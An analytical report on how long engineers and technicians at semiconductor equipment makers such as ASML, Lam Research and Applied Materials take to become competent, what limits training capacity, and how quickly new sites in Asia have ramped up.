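In the first year, besides the fall of more than 9% in reports of faulty material, the company reduced the amount of scrap by over 8% and its cost by more than 30%. It estimated the savings and efficiency gains in Austin alone at over $550,000. If the reductions were close to 8% and 30%, the average scrapped item cost about a quarter less than before. Sign-offs could have had this effect by preventing expensive mistakes in particular, but one or two costly accidents in the previous year could produce the same pattern. The company also doesn't say how its output or mix of products changed.

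These results measure the quality of work but not how fast people learn. The rule might even slow some beginners down when no qualified trainer is on shift. Applied Materials presumably has records of how many days each new employee takes to earn each sign-off, which would be far better evidence on assemblers than anything now public.

### Design engineers

The nearest thing to a training time for design engineers comes from Ton Peijnenburg, a manager at VDL ETG, which makes modules for ASML. In Bits & Chips' *Piecing together the systems puzzle is a collaborative effort*, a 2022 discussion, he recalled that when he worked at Philips thirty years earlier, the company gave new engineers two years to grow into the role, two more to earn back their cost and another two to make it money. Taken literally, that schedule means an engineer broke even after four years.

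The comparison has some basis, since ASML grew out of Philips. But this is one person's memory of the early 1990s, and it is better evidence of how long Philips was willing to wait than of how fast its engineers learned. Peijnenburg said that companies can no longer wait that long and now give architects, the engineers who make sure a machine's parts work together, responsibility with little preparation. That does not necessarily mean they become competent sooner.

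New architects at ASML get a senior colleague as a coach and can join a development programme, followed by a masterclass for senior architects. Roelof Klunder, who leads the company's electrical architects, said that most architects can handle a single subsystem but that overseeing a change's effect on the whole machine is much harder. His colleague Jan van Vlerken said that the machines are now so complex that it is almost impossible for one person to have a complete overview. If so, time to independence is the wrong measure for a system architect, because even the best ones depend on a group. The time someone takes to become responsible for one subsystem would be a more useful measure, but ASML has not published that either. ASML's *The perks of working in mechanical development* mentions a "steep learning curve" and plenty of help from colleagues but gives no duration.

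The only evidence for optics is indirect. ASML's *NPI Production engineer* notice is for a job between design and manufacturing, preparing new optical modules for production. Applicants need at least three years' experience in high-tech production, but that requirement doesn't show how long they train once hired. ASML also says employees should ideally stay in a position for at least three years before applying for another, so that they have time to learn and contribute. This suggests ASML expects most people to learn the job in less than three years. That is a loose upper bound, and the actual time could be six months or two and a half years.

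Studies of software engineers outside toolmaking give shorter times. In *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019), interviewees felt they had settled into a new team after two to six months, and people with little work experience generally needed at least a month more. New software staff at Beko, a home appliance maker, typically need guidance for about two months, according to *LACY* (2026). Hardware designers at a toolmaker probably take longer, because a mechanical designer may wait months for a prototype before finding out that a part vibrates too much, while a programmer can often test a change the same day.

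A new designer can presumably do supervised work within months. Taking responsibility for a component or a small subsystem might take one to three years, a guess based on Philips' two years and ASML's three-year rule. Nobody has published data that would confirm it.

### Process engineers in development

Process engineers who develop new recipes (combinations of tool settings) are the only group in this part of the industry whose performance researchers have compared by level of experience. The main aim of *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) was to compare people with algorithms, which first required measuring how well Lam Research's process engineers performed.

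The researchers built a simulator of one process, etching a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide. Players chose a recipe of settings such as pressure, power and temperature, and the simulator returned measurements and a picture of the resulting hole. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000 for running the tool. Players tried to reach the target shape as cheaply as possible. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of producing that shape.

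Six engineers with PhDs took part, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. The senior engineers spent roughly half as much as the juniors to make the same progress. The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000, enough for about 84 recipes in 21 batches at the engineers' average batch size.

This is direct evidence that process engineers become more productive with experience, and that new engineers with PhDs are still some way from their best. It is much weaker evidence of when they improve, because nobody with between one and seven years' experience played. Costs could have halved by falling about 9% a year for seven years, but the whole improvement could just as easily have come in the first two.

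Each group had only three people, so one unusually good or bad player could also change the result a lot. Engineers who stay for seven years may have been better than average when they joined, so some of the gap may not come from learning. The game measured the cost of experiments on a single simulated step, whereas a process engineer at work also has to cope with drifting tools, imperfect measurements and customers.

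The juniors followed much the same path to the target as the seniors but spent more. So a new PhD can probably contribute within the first year and keep improving for several more. This fits Applied Materials' graduate programme, which suggests that its managers consider two years normal for a process engineer in the field, although that job involves adjusting an existing process for a customer rather than developing a new one.

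### How good the evidence is for each job

The evidence tends to be better for jobs that someone outside the company asks about. Governments ask how long an apprenticeship lasts, and a magazine's training awards give Applied Materials a reason to report how fast its service engineers learn. No one seems to ask the same about system architects, whose competence is also harder to define and probably takes longer to reach. The published figures therefore over-represent jobs that people learn fairly quickly, and their average would understate how long a toolmaker's workforce as a whole takes to become competent.

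| Job | Best public evidence | Likely time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service engineer | Times stated by several toolmakers | 6–12 months to independence, or 12–24 on EUV | Low to moderate |
| Assembler with vocational training | Job notices without durations | 3–9 months to build one type of module with little supervision | Low: mostly a guess |
| Factory technician straight from high school | Standards for Applied Materials' apprenticeship, plus Micron's | About 2 years to qualify | High for the planned length; low for how long the skills really take |
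| Test technician | Job notices without durations | 6–18 months to independence | Very low: a guess between assembly and EUV service |
| Process engineer in development | Lam Research's experiment with six engineers | Under a year to contribute, then several years of improvement | Moderate that experience matters; low on the timing |
| Design engineer | One recollection from Philips and ASML's three-year rule | 1–3 years to take charge of a component or small subsystem | Very low |

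The number of machines a toolmaker can ship next year depends more on assemblers and testers than on designers. A shortage of experienced designers mainly delays the next generation of machines. The weakest estimates, which are those for designers, therefore matter least for next year's shipments.

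## What limits how fast new people can be trained?

A new engineer cannot practise a repair until a machine needs it, so each person learns more slowly when chances to practise are scarce. A company can also train only as many people at once as its trainers, training machines and mentors can handle. Adding classrooms doesn't help an engineer who is waiting for a rare fault, and broken machines are of little use to beginners if nobody has time to supervise them.

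### Waiting for machines to break

Suppose each machine needs a certain repair r times a year, and a learner has access to M machines. The repair then comes up rM times a year, and practising it n times takes n/(rM) years on average. That time doubles if the repair is needed half as often, or if the learner has access to half as many machines.

A reasonable minimum for n is three, so that the learner can watch the repair once, do it once with help and do it once while a mentor checks. The table illustrates this with two repairs in a fab with ten identical machines, using invented failure rates.

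| | Common repair | Rare repair |
|---|---|---|
| Times a year on each machine (r) | 4 | 0.25 |
| Times a year in the fab (rM) | 40 | 2.5 |
| Time to practise three times, if always present | 4 weeks | 14 months |
| Same, if on shift a quarter of the time | 4 months | almost 5 years |
| Same, if two learners on the shift also take turns | 7 months | almost 10 years |

ASML's first-line engineers are at the fab for a quarter of all hours. This mainly limits how many breakdowns a learner sees, because the company can schedule routine maintenance for when the learner is there.

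ASML puts the time to reach independence on EUV at 18 months. By then, this learner would have been present for about 15 of the common repairs and one of the rare ones, so even an independent engineer has not practised every repair. How soon a learner becomes independent depends mostly on how often common faults occur, and how long it takes to become an expert depends on how often rare ones do.

Training also takes longer when there are more kinds of repair to learn. KLA has more than 200 types of product, and one tool can have over 16,000 parts and 300 units that engineers replace in the field. Suppose a KLA engineer looks after 17 identical tools alone, about the company's average per engineer, and each of the 300 units lasts 20 years on average. She would replace about 255 units a year. Because failures come at random, she would replace some units repeatedly before others failed at all.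 She would replace half of the 300 kinds at least once within ten months, but would need 2.7 years to reach 90% and over seven years to reach them all. The 20-year average is invented too, and real engineers' tools are rarely all identical, which would slow her down further.

ASML's engineers get few chances to practise any one repair. With about two support staff per machine, a repair that each machine needs once every two years would come to the average engineer once every four years. ASML can shorten the wait by letting people specialise, but then each engineer can cover fewer faults alone. The ratio also seems to have risen, which would leave learners with less practice. An apparently older ASML careers page mentions more than 4,000 machines and 6,000 support engineers, or about 1.5 engineers per machine. Newer EUV machines probably need more staff each, so the increase doesn't mean that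 ASML is overstaffed.

Hiring well ahead of demand also spreads the same repairs over more learners. Several people can watch a colleague replace a pump, but only one or two can do it. Sending recruits to a site with more machines helps, which may be one reason ASML trains its Taichung recruits in Kaohsiung and Lam Research sends its Arizona recruits to Taiwan. More reliable machines make the problem worse because they need fewer repairs, so each engineer has had less practice when a repair is needed.

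Trainees don't have to wait for a rare fault to occur if a trainer can stage it on a training machine, but someone has to provide the machine and the trainer. Simulators might also remove the wait for some faults.

### Training centres and what their numbers mean

ASML opened its EUV training centre in Tainan in 2020 with 14 trainers, and expected it to develop 360 engineers a year for itself and its customers, or about 26 per trainer. The centre in Phoenix has 14 classrooms and a cleanroom. ASML expects to train more than 1,000 engineers a year there, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *ASML Unveils Technical Academy In Phoenix* (2025). ASML's Clayton Patch told Cherney of Reuters that the company eventually expects to train 2,000 a year and can run the building around the clock.

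The training numbers for Phoenix and Tainan probably count different things, although they make Phoenix look about three times as productive. Tainan teaches only EUV, while Phoenix also teaches DUV, metrology and inspection. Phoenix's thousand people include existing staff and customers' engineers as well as recruits. An experienced engineer taking a two-day update could count the same as a beginner taking a long first course.

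If each classroom in Phoenix held six learners for 50 weeks a year, the centre could provide roughly 4,200 learner-weeks of training, or about four weeks each for a thousand people. New first-line engineers at ASML spend about 13 weeks travelling for training in their first year. If they did all of it in Phoenix, the centre would have room for about 320 of them. A second shift would double that, provided ASML could find the trainers. The true capacity could easily be half or double this estimate, because the class size comes from Applied Materials and the calculation ignores the cleanroom.

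The same reasoning casts some doubt on the figure of 360 engineers in Tainan. ASML's instructors also develop courses, maintain the training machines and travel for about 30% of their time, partly to teach elsewhere, according to *CS Global Training Center*, the company's notice for a DUV instructor in Linkou, Taiwan. If each of the 14 trainers taught six people at a time for 30 weeks a year, the 360 engineers would get seven weeks each. Either many of them do part of their training elsewhere, or some are experienced engineers on shorter courses.

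ASML's annual training total probably counts attendances, with many people included several times. At the company's press conference in January 2026, Monique Mols, its head of media relations, said that about 400 employees train at the Eindhoven academy on an average day, and about 26,500 people a year. The annual figure is more than half of ASML's workforce. Assuming 250 working days a year, it works out to just under four days of training per person counted.

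Applied Materials gave 9,000 students a total of 46,000 days of training in fiscal 2019, according to Training magazine. That is about five days each, although many of its courses for new hires take eight to ten weeks. Even if the company had spent all those days on such courses, it could have taught only about 900 to 1,150 people. It presumably taught far fewer new engineers than that, and none of them would have been able to work independently straight after the classroom training.

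### Which places are scarce?

Buildings are probably not the main constraint. ASML spent €13.5 million over two years to set up the Tainan centre, the Taipei Times reported. That is €37,500 for each person the centre can train in a year, or less than €4,000 per learner if it runs for ten years. Trainers' wages, upkeep and the learners' own pay are extra, but a company that sells machines for hundreds of millions of dollars can afford them.

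ASML has to plan training capacity early. It planned more training centres in 2016, when it foresaw growth in EUV machines. The last of these, in Phoenix, began training in 2024 and became fully operational in 2025. ASML now has nine centres worldwide.

Training machines are harder to provide, because a toolmaker cannot sell a machine it keeps for training. According to Purpose Jobs' *How KLA is Fueling Ideas Through Tailored Continuous Learning*, KLA has more than 140 tools and 100 cleanroom bays in eight training centres, and recently doubled the size of its Korean centre. Even if every tool were different, 140 could not cover 200 types of product, so learners on the remaining types have to practise on a similar tool, in a factory or at a customer's site. Applied Materials equipped a new training facility in Albany, New York, with six dedicated tools, according to Training magazine.

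When demand requires it, ASML's instructors in Linkou teach from four in the afternoon until three in the morning. An evening shift lets two classes use the same machine in a day but does not add trainers, which suggests that machines or cleanroom space sometimes run short before trainers do.

Trainers may be easier to find than mentors. The Linkou notice requires experience of teaching or passing on technical knowledge, while experience of maintaining chipmaking tools is only listed as preferred. In principle, ASML can hire a good teacher from outside and teach that person the machine, but mentors who have already seen the machine's rarest faults have to come from within the company.

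### What remote classes can and cannot do

During the pandemic, Applied Materials trained more people per instructor by moving the theory part of its courses to video. It raised the class size from six to ten and thought 25 might be possible. The company reported saving $20 million in training costs in fiscal 2022 and cutting instructors' travel costs by more than 90%.

If only theory classes grow, the increase from six to ten people per class lets the company train less than two-thirds more engineers, because practical work still takes as long as before. For example, if instructors spend half their time on theory and half on practical work, each can teach 25% more people. With 25 people in each theory class, the gain is about 60%, and it could never exceed 100%, however large the classes.

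Applied Materials also moved the practical work from its training centres to its factories and the students' own regions. This freed up the centres but gave more work to the experienced people who sign off tasks at the new locations.

The company has also redesigned its courses so that half of the instruction is on-demand lessons, which don't need a live instructor. More than 900 engineers completed the new courses, and Applied Materials reported that their average labour hours improved by over 20%, which let it avoid hiring more than 200 additional engineers. These figures are consistent, since 900 people who need a fifth less time for each job can do the work of 1,125. This assumes that they spend all their time on such jobs, and the company doesn't say how it ruled out other causes. Still, making existing staff faster is attractive when mentors are scarce, because fewer beginners then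 need one.

### Mentors

More than 400 mentors coached and assessed Applied Materials' field engineers in fiscal 2019. Three years later, the company had more than 8,000 field engineers, and 10 to 20% of them were taking part in certification at any time. If the number of mentors had not changed, each would have had two to four learners.

A new hire who has 133 days to complete about a hundred tasks for a certification needs roughly one sign-off every working day. A mentor with four such learners would have to check about four tasks a day, on top of coaching and any repair work of their own. Mentors can probably check several small tasks together, and experienced engineers working towards a higher level need less help.

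The average also does not show local shortages. Applied Materials had 625 active certifications and eight regions, with fewer mentors than certifications. A mentor for etch tools in Singapore cannot help someone learning a deposition tool in Germany. A company might therefore have enough mentors in total but too few for its newest product, which is likely where it most needs people.

### How fast a workforce can grow

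The number of mentors depends on how many competent people the company already has, so growth feeds on itself. Suppose mentors can take learners equal to a share c of competent staff, and training takes T years. A company with 1,000 competent engineers and c = 0.2 can train 200 more. When they finish, it has 1,200 and can train 240, and so on. If nobody leaves, the workforce grows by a factor of 1 + c every T years, which corresponds to a steady growth rate of

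g = ln(1 + c)/T.

The company can grow by about 12% a year if T is 1.5 years, ASML's time to independence on EUV. It can grow by 35% a year if T is 0.52 years, the 190 days that Applied Materials' new hires take to become proficient. These are continuous rates, so a workforce growing at 35% would be 42% larger after a year. The two times measure different milestones, so the difference in results only illustrates how much T affects growth.

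People do leave, however. Let a be the share of competent staff who leave each year, and S the number of competent staff today. To grow at rate g, the company needs (g + a)S newly competent people a year. Those who will finish in T years must start now, when the workforce is smaller by a factor of exp(gT), so today's intake has to be (g + a)S·exp(gT). Adding up the intakes of the past T years gives the number of people in training, (g + a)S(exp(gT) − 1)/g. This can be at most cS, which leads to

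exp(gT) = 1 + cg/(g + a).

If 10% of competent engineers leave each year (a = 0.1), growth falls to about 3% a year when training takes 18 months (T = 1.5) and 26% when it takes 190 days (T = 0.52). Departures hurt a company that trains slowly much more because each replacement occupies a training place for longer. For example, if a company has 1,000 competent engineers and 200 training places, 100 engineers leave each year. When training takes 18 months, their replacements fill 150 of the places and leave only 50 for growth. When it takes 190 days, they fill only 52. The workforce can grow only if c, the number of training places per competent engineer, is greater than aT.

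### Realistic values

Both c = 0.2 and a = 0.1 are assumptions. No toolmaker publishes c, though ASML could probably estimate it. According to its annual report (ASML, 2025), its factories now have a dashboard that tracks time-to-competence, but the report doesn't include any results.

Applied Materials' certification scheme provides the best substitute. If the 10 to 20% of field engineers taking part were all learners and everyone else were competent, c would be between 0.11 and 0.25. The share of beginners is lower than that, because some participants are experienced engineers seeking a higher level. However, the mentors might have been able to handle more people than they had. The company's apprenticeship in California allows one apprentice for each skilled worker, which would permit a c of up to 1, but that is a legal limit and would not be a sensible plan for a whole factory.

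There is better evidence on attrition. ASML's attrition rate was 4.1% in 2025 and 3.8% in 2024, below the industry average in every country where it operates. This company-wide rate may leave out some departures, because ASML calculates it differently from the turnover rate in European reporting standards. But it is consistent with ASML's other figures. The company grew from 28,073 employees at the end of 2020 to 44,175 at the end of 2025, according to Stock Analysis' *ASML Holding N.V. (ASML)* (2026). That growth, plus replacements for about 4% of staff a year, would have required about 24,000 hires, or 54% of the present workforce. This is close to the 52% of employees who, ASML reports, have been there for less than five years.

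Attrition is higher elsewhere. Applied Materials cites industry averages that correspond to attrition of 18% in fiscal 2022 and 10% in fiscal 2023, although its own retention is better. Companies also lose people through layoffs. In October 2025, Applied Materials approved a plan to cut about 4% of its staff, according to *Applied Materials announces workforce reduction plan impacting 4 percent of staff* (2025). If the cuts fell evenly, its field service lost about the same share of its people as ASML loses in a normal year. ASML's plan to cut 1,700 jobs should matter less here, because it mainly affects management and support roles while manufacturing and customer support continue to grow, according to Evertiq's *ASML plans 1700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026).

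A promotion also counts as a departure for the team that loses the engineer. If first-line engineers moved to another job after eight years on average, those moves alone would add about 12 percentage points to the annual departure rate, a. But many of these engineers become second-line engineers or trainers, so the company keeps their knowledge and may gain places for learners.

The table varies c and a within these ranges.

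| Learners per competent employee (c) | Share leaving each year (a) | Growth if T = 1.5 years | Growth if T = 0.52 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 12% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 4.1%, as at ASML | 8% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 3% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 18%, industry average in 2022 | −4% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 10% | −3% | 9% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 14% | 56% |

Mentoring capacity, c, affects growth more than turnover does. With 18 months of training and 10% of staff leaving each year, doubling c raises growth from 3% to 14%, while halving departures raises it only to 8%. Halving the training time raises it to 15%. Of mentoring capacity, turnover and training time, mentoring capacity is the least certain. A toolmaker with low turnover, such as ASML, has little to gain from better retention and would do better to free up its mentors' time.

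### Where the formula is too simple

The formula assumes that everyone who finishes training can immediately support a share of the next learners. Companies may want mentors to have worked for longer. Applied Materials' Californian apprenticeship requires the skilled worker who teaches to have three years' experience. If all mentors needed three years with the company and nobody left, growth with c = 0.2 would fall from 12% to about 11% for T = 1.5, and from 35% to 21% for T = 0.52. Shorter training would therefore help less than the formula suggests, because a beginner who became competent in six months would still have to wait two and a half years to become a mentor.

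Course places could also run out before mentors do. A toolmaker with 8,000 competent field engineers, 10% of whom leave each year, would have to hire about 3,300 people a year to grow that workforce by 26% a year. At eight to ten weeks of classes each, the new hires would need 130,000 to 165,000 training days a year. Applied Materials provided 46,000 in fiscal 2019, for all its students. It could add places within a couple of years, as ASML did in Tainan, but could not have grown that fast with the courses it had.

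A company can exceed the steady rate for a while by giving each mentor more learners, but this leaves mentors less time for their other work and may lower the quality of training. ASML's headcount grew by 14% in 2021, 22% in 2022 and 8.5% in 2023. If every job had taken 18 months to learn and departures had been near today's rate, learners would have averaged about 30% of the number of competent staff over those three years. The burden on mentors was probably lighter than that, because many jobs at ASML are quicker to learn and headcount includes people from the day they arrive.

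ASML's headcount then grew by only 3.8% in 2024 and 0.3% in 2025, though not evenly across departments. People hired in the 2022 boom now have at least three years' experience, enough to teach under the Californian rule. ASML therefore probably has more potential mentors per learner than it did in 2022, and could train new people faster than the steady rate for a year or two.

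## How quickly have new sites in Malaysia, Singapore and Korea ramped up?

Lam Research started building a factory in Batu Kawan, Malaysia, in May 2020 and had shipped its first modules by September 2021. Reaching large volumes took perhaps another three years, partly because of an industry downturn. Applied Materials officially opened an extension in Singapore in June 2026, probably about four years after breaking ground, and the new plant was already producing in volume by then. Most of the recent sites in Korea are for repairing machines, developing them or training people, not for building machines.

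New factories start with hardly any experienced staff, so their output could help show how quickly people learn. However, toolmakers publish output much less often than opening dates and hiring plans. A long ramp also need not mean that people learned slowly, because a plant needs a building, suppliers and orders before it can be full.

### Lam Research in Batu Kawan

Batu Kawan is an industrial park in Penang, a Malaysian state that already had a large electronics industry. Lam had sold and serviced tools in Southeast Asia since 1992 but had never built them there. In December 2020 Mike Snell, who ran Lam's manufacturing, said the company had been working on the Batu Kawan project for more than two years, according to *US-based chip gear giant Lam Research's largest facility to be built* (2020) from MIDA, Malaysia's investment agency. Planning therefore began at least 17 months before construction.

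| Date | Event | Months from start of construction |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Lam decides on Malaysia | −8 |
| February 2020 | Lam announces the plant | −3 |
| May 2020 | Construction starts | 0 |
| August 2020 | Lam has 8 employees for the plant | 3 |
| May 2021 | Operations begin | 12 |
| August 2021 | Official opening, with 450 employees | 15 |
| By mid-September 2021 | First modules have shipped | 16 at most |
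| End of 2021 | Lam plans to have more than 600 employees | 19 |
| 2022 | Chief executive calls the ramp on track but incomplete | 20–31 |
| June 2024 | Highest volume in the company is still an aim | 49 |
| May 2025 | Chief executive reports significant output | 60 |

Lam's plant was large, at 800,000 square feet, but it was operating within a year. Andrew Goh, who runs Lam's business in Southeast Asia, told Ng (2020) that construction had begun on time despite the pandemic and that the first staff were working from a temporary site in Bayan Lepas, elsewhere in Penang. For comparison, Goh later told Tech Wire Asia (2026) that the shell of a new fab takes at least 12 to 18 months to build, though a toolmaker's factory is probably simpler than a fab.

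Lam also hired much faster than planned. It originally expected to add about 350 jobs over three years, according to Evertiq's *Lam Research to expand global footprint*. At the opening, 18 months after the announcement, chief executive Tim Archer said the Malaysian operation had grown from eight employees to 450 in a year, according to Buletin Mutiara's *Lam Research marks an important milestone*. Unless some had transferred from elsewhere in Lam, about 98% of the staff had therefore been with the company for less than a year, and the average was about six months if they had joined at an even pace. Buletin Mutiara's article could also mean that more than 350 of them joined after operations began in May, in which case most had been there for less than three months.

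Eight people could not have trained the other 442. If Lam hired at an even pace, it added about 37 people a month. If each took six months to learn the job, the plant had about 220 learners at any time. At the ratio assumed in the growth formula earlier, one learner for every five competent employees, it would have needed 1,100 competent employees to mentor them. The actual need was probably smaller, because Lam was hiring logistics and supply-chain staff as well as technicians and assemblers, according to Malay Mail. But most of the expertise must have come from Lam's factories elsewhere, in person or through written procedures and video. A single site can grow many times faster than the company that owns it, as long as the company's other sites can provide mentors.

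Lam doesn't seem to have published where the first Malaysian staff trained. The plant's managers knew Lam's other operations. Snell had run the factories in Oregon and in Osan, Korea, and Soon Kuek, the plant's first general manager, had spent more than 20 years in the United States and worked in Lam's supply chain. Technicians joined while the pandemic restricted travel, so they may have found it harder to visit the other factories. Goh told Ng that Lam chose Penang for people with experience in fields such as aerospace and health products manufacturing. There is no public count of how many recruits came from those industries, so it is unclear whether the plant was teaching beginners or retraining skilled technicians.

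### When did it become Lam's largest factory?

Batu Kawan was Lam's largest plant by floor area from the day it opened. SemiAnalysis' *Lam Research Is Outsourcing More Than 1/3 Of Their Manufacturing To Malaysia* estimates that it increased the company's manufacturing and warehouse space by nearly 50%. Its share of Lam's output took much longer to approach its share of floor space. Archer said in 2022 that it would be the largest factory in the network once fully ramped, but "not today". In June 2024, Kaur's *For Malaysia’s NSS to succeed, parents must encourage kids to study engineering* still described the highest volume as something Lam was working towards.

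Archer gave the clearest account of the ramp at an investor conference in May 2025 (transcript, *GLAM Research at Bernstein Conference*, 2025; "GLAM" is a transcription error). He said the plant had been a "drag" on profits until it was full, and that Lam began to see significant output from it only as the company came out of the downturn. New facilities like it then helped raise gross margin by about two percentage points. Archer did not say in which month the plant filled up, or whether it had overtaken Lam's other factories. Snell had predicted in 2020 that it would do so within five years. It may well have, but Lam does not seem to have announced it.

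Lam had little reason to hurry when customers were buying fewer tools, so a half-empty plant during a downturn doesn't show that its workers learned slowly. New assemblers may have had more time to learn in a quiet period, but they would also have had fewer modules to practise on.

The last public headcount figure for the plant seems to be a plan for more than 600 people by the end of 2021. SemiAnalysis expected a workforce of about that size to make billions of dollars of equipment a year. Even $2 billion would be more than $3 million per employee. Six hundred people would be only 2.5% of Lam's present staff, in a plant that provided about a third of its factory and warehouse space. The number is probably higher now, but Lam evidently doesn't need thousands of new assemblers to add a lot of capacity.

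In May 2024 Lam opened an automated warehouse next to the plant, which it supplies with thousands of parts a day, according to Lam Research (2024). A year later Lam was looking for a training manager in Batu Kawan to get its Asian factories to adopt common standards, records and performance measures, according to Lam Research's *Manager, Global Manufacturing Academy* (2025). Lam may therefore have, or soon have, good data on how long its assemblers take to learn.

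### Applied Materials in Singapore

Applied Materials opened a small sales and service office in Singapore in 1991 and gradually turned it into its largest manufacturing site outside the United States. It had more than 2,500 employees there when it broke ground on an extension, according to FutureCIO's *Applied Materials expands SG operations over 8 years*. The article doesn't date the groundbreaking, but it was probably in 2022, because the extension was part of an eight-year plan called Singapore 2030.

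Applied Materials opened its Tampines campus in June 2026. The campus cost $500 million and more than doubles the company's advanced cleanroom space in Singapore (Applied Materials, 2026). The company said the plant was already operating at volume production, and it expected to add about 1,000 local jobs "over the next few years". At the opening, Singapore's deputy prime minister said the jobs would be in manufacturing, research and development, headquarters and field services (Gan, 2026, *Speech By Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong*).

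The plant evidently started production without most of those people. Gan put the existing workforce at more than 2,000, compared with more than 2,500 at the time of the ground-breaking. Both figures are rounded minimums, so the workforce could have grown somewhat, but they are no evidence that Applied Materials hired hundreds of people in advance. Experienced staff from its older Singapore buildings probably started up the new one.

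"Volume production" could also mean that the plant is making only a small part of what it could. An undated Straits Times article, republished by the Singapore Economic Development Board, reported that the plant had started operations earlier that year and would employ 1,000 people "once it is fully functional". The article probably predates the official opening, so the plant may have been running well before the ceremony, but the article doesn't show how close the plant was to full operation by June 2026. Some of the 1,000 could be transfers from the older buildings, since the new jobs that Gan described include work outside the factory. Applied Materials has published neither the plant's output nor its planned maximum, so outsiders can't tell how far the ramp has progressed.

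Applied Materials is hiring slowly for a company with so many experienced people nearby. If the 1,000 recruits arrive evenly over three years and each takes six months to learn the job, there would be about 170 learners at a time, or fewer than nine for every hundred existing employees. The company could probably train several times as many at once, so something other than mentoring capacity probably limits hiring. It may also be investing early in people it will need later. It plans to offer 100 internships a year by 2027 and is funding a professorship at the Singapore Institute of Technology, which will support training for advanced manufacturing jobs.

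Lam is also expanding in Singapore, but without a factory. It plans to add about 200 jobs there in 2026, nearly 90% of them for engineers and technical specialists, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Lam Research to add 200 semiconductor roles in Singapore*. The recruits will work in areas such as high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and service technology. That is a large number for the region, where Lam had about 260 employees in 2020, not counting the new factory. The recruits will help customers use Lam's tools, but they won't directly increase the number of tools Lam can build.

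### Which Korean sites build machines?

Several sites have opened in Korea in quick succession, but only some of them increase the number of machines a toolmaker can make. News reports tend to describe all of them as major expansions.

| Site | Opened | Main work | Builds machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, Hwaseong campus | November 2025 | Repair, training, customer support | No |
| Lam, Korea Technology Center in Yongin | April 2022 | Research and development | No |
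| Lam, Yongin campus | October 2024 | Development, training, offices | Reports differ |
| Lam, manufacturing division | 2011 | Manufacturing | Yes |
| KLA, enlarged training centre | Recently | Training | No |
| ASM, Hwaseong centre | Recently | Development and manufacturing | Yes |

In May 2021, ASML announced a 240 billion won (about $210 million) campus in Hwaseong. It planned to employ more than 300 additional specialists, according to KED Global's *K-Semiconductor Belt*. Construction began 18 months later, in November 2022, and took three years, according to Asia Economy's *ASML Completes Hwaseong Campus*. The campus's repair centre restores used parts so that Korean customers don't have to wait for replacements from abroad. A training centre with 25 full-time instructors followed in February 2026, replacing two older centres in Hwaseong and Yongin, Asia Business Daily reported.

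About 1,500 ASML employees were to move to the campus from the company's other offices around Hwaseong, according to The Korea Times' *ASML completes construction of chip equipment plant in Korea* (2025), so the opening itself added no staff. ASML doesn't seem to have reported how many of the 300 specialists it has hired. Construction took more than twice as long as Lam's at Batu Kawan, even though ASML had very few people to train before it could move in.

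Lam has been in Korea since 1989 and has built tools there since it set up a manufacturing division in 2011. By May 2023 it had exported more than 10,000 units from Korea, according to Asia Economy's *US Lam Research Strengthens Support for Samsung and Hynix*. That is more than 800 a year on average, though a "unit" may be a module and not a complete tool. Annual figures for the first few years would be very useful because they would show how a completed ramp-up progressed, but Lam has published only the total.

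Lam's newer buildings in Yongin are mainly for work other than manufacturing. The Korea Technology Center opened in April 2022 with more than 100 research and development staff, according to Lee's *Lam Research, the World's 3rd Largest Semiconductor Equipment Company, Establishes R&D Center*. Lam then added an office building, planning to move its Korean headquarters and a training centre there, and opened the whole campus in October 2024. Asia Economy's *10 Years of Practical Training, in Just 2 Years* reported that the campus also brought together manufacturing plants, and Daum's *Lam Research opens new Yongin campus targeting local chip talent* lists Yongin among Lam's manufacturing locations. The earlier plans for the campus mention only development, training and offices, so any manufacturing in Yongin may be in a separate building.

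ASM, a separate company from ASML, is the clearest case of a new Korean site that adds production. It spent $100 million on a centre in Hwaseong that significantly expands its manufacturing capacity. ASM had already been in Korea for 30 years, so it was extending an existing base, as Applied Materials was in Singapore.

### The hiring drives in Taiwan

ASML and Lam are each hiring about 1,000 people in Taiwan in 2026, mostly to work beside existing teams. ASML raised its target from 600 to 1,000 in May, according to Focus Taiwan's *ASML plans to hire 1,000 in Taiwan to meet client demand growth* (2026). The new hires will work mainly in customer support, manufacturing and the supply chain. Lam plans to hire more than 1,000 engineers as it expands technical support for chipmakers, according to DIGITIMES's *Lam Research to hire 1,000-plus engineers in Taiwan on AI chip demand*.

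ASML has more than 4,500 employees in Taiwan, so it is adding about 22 recruits for every 100 employees, compared with about 13 under its original target. When managers raised the target, they presumably thought they could absorb the extra 400 recruits. This is weak evidence that a site can mentor 20 learners for every 100 competent employees, at least for a year. However, some of the recruits will replace people who leave, and some of the existing 4,500 are still learning.

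Some of this hiring is for factories. ASML makes components in Taiwan, assembles EUV machines for local customers and is building another site in New Taipei. In March it recruited assembly and installation engineers for its Linkou factory on a university campus, giving priority to applicants who could start by June (ASML, 2026). The installation engineers work on complete machines in the Linkou cleanroom and at customers' fabs, and spend 25 to 30% of the year travelling. ASML wants an engineering background for both jobs, whereas its assemblers in Veldhoven need only a vocational qualification. The Taiwanese recruits may therefore learn the theory more quickly, although many will have less practical experience.

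ASML's new site in New Taipei will make DUV modules. ASML has published a training time for some of the site's staff, which is rare for a new factory. Its manufacturing engineers were to train for about six months of 2026 in the Netherlands or Wilton, Connecticut, according to ASML's notice *D&E Field*. They will solve problems on the production line and maintain the work instructions. According to the notice, not all the design documentation is up to date, so they will have to learn some of what they need from the people who already build the modules.

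ASML planned to have about 50 people in this engineering team and 15 more monitoring suppliers' quality, nearly as many in total as the 70 or so in manufacturing. If all 50 trained abroad for six months, their training would take 25 person-years before the factory was running normally. The six months don't measure how long engineers take to become independent, because ASML was looking for experienced people and they will keep learning after they return.

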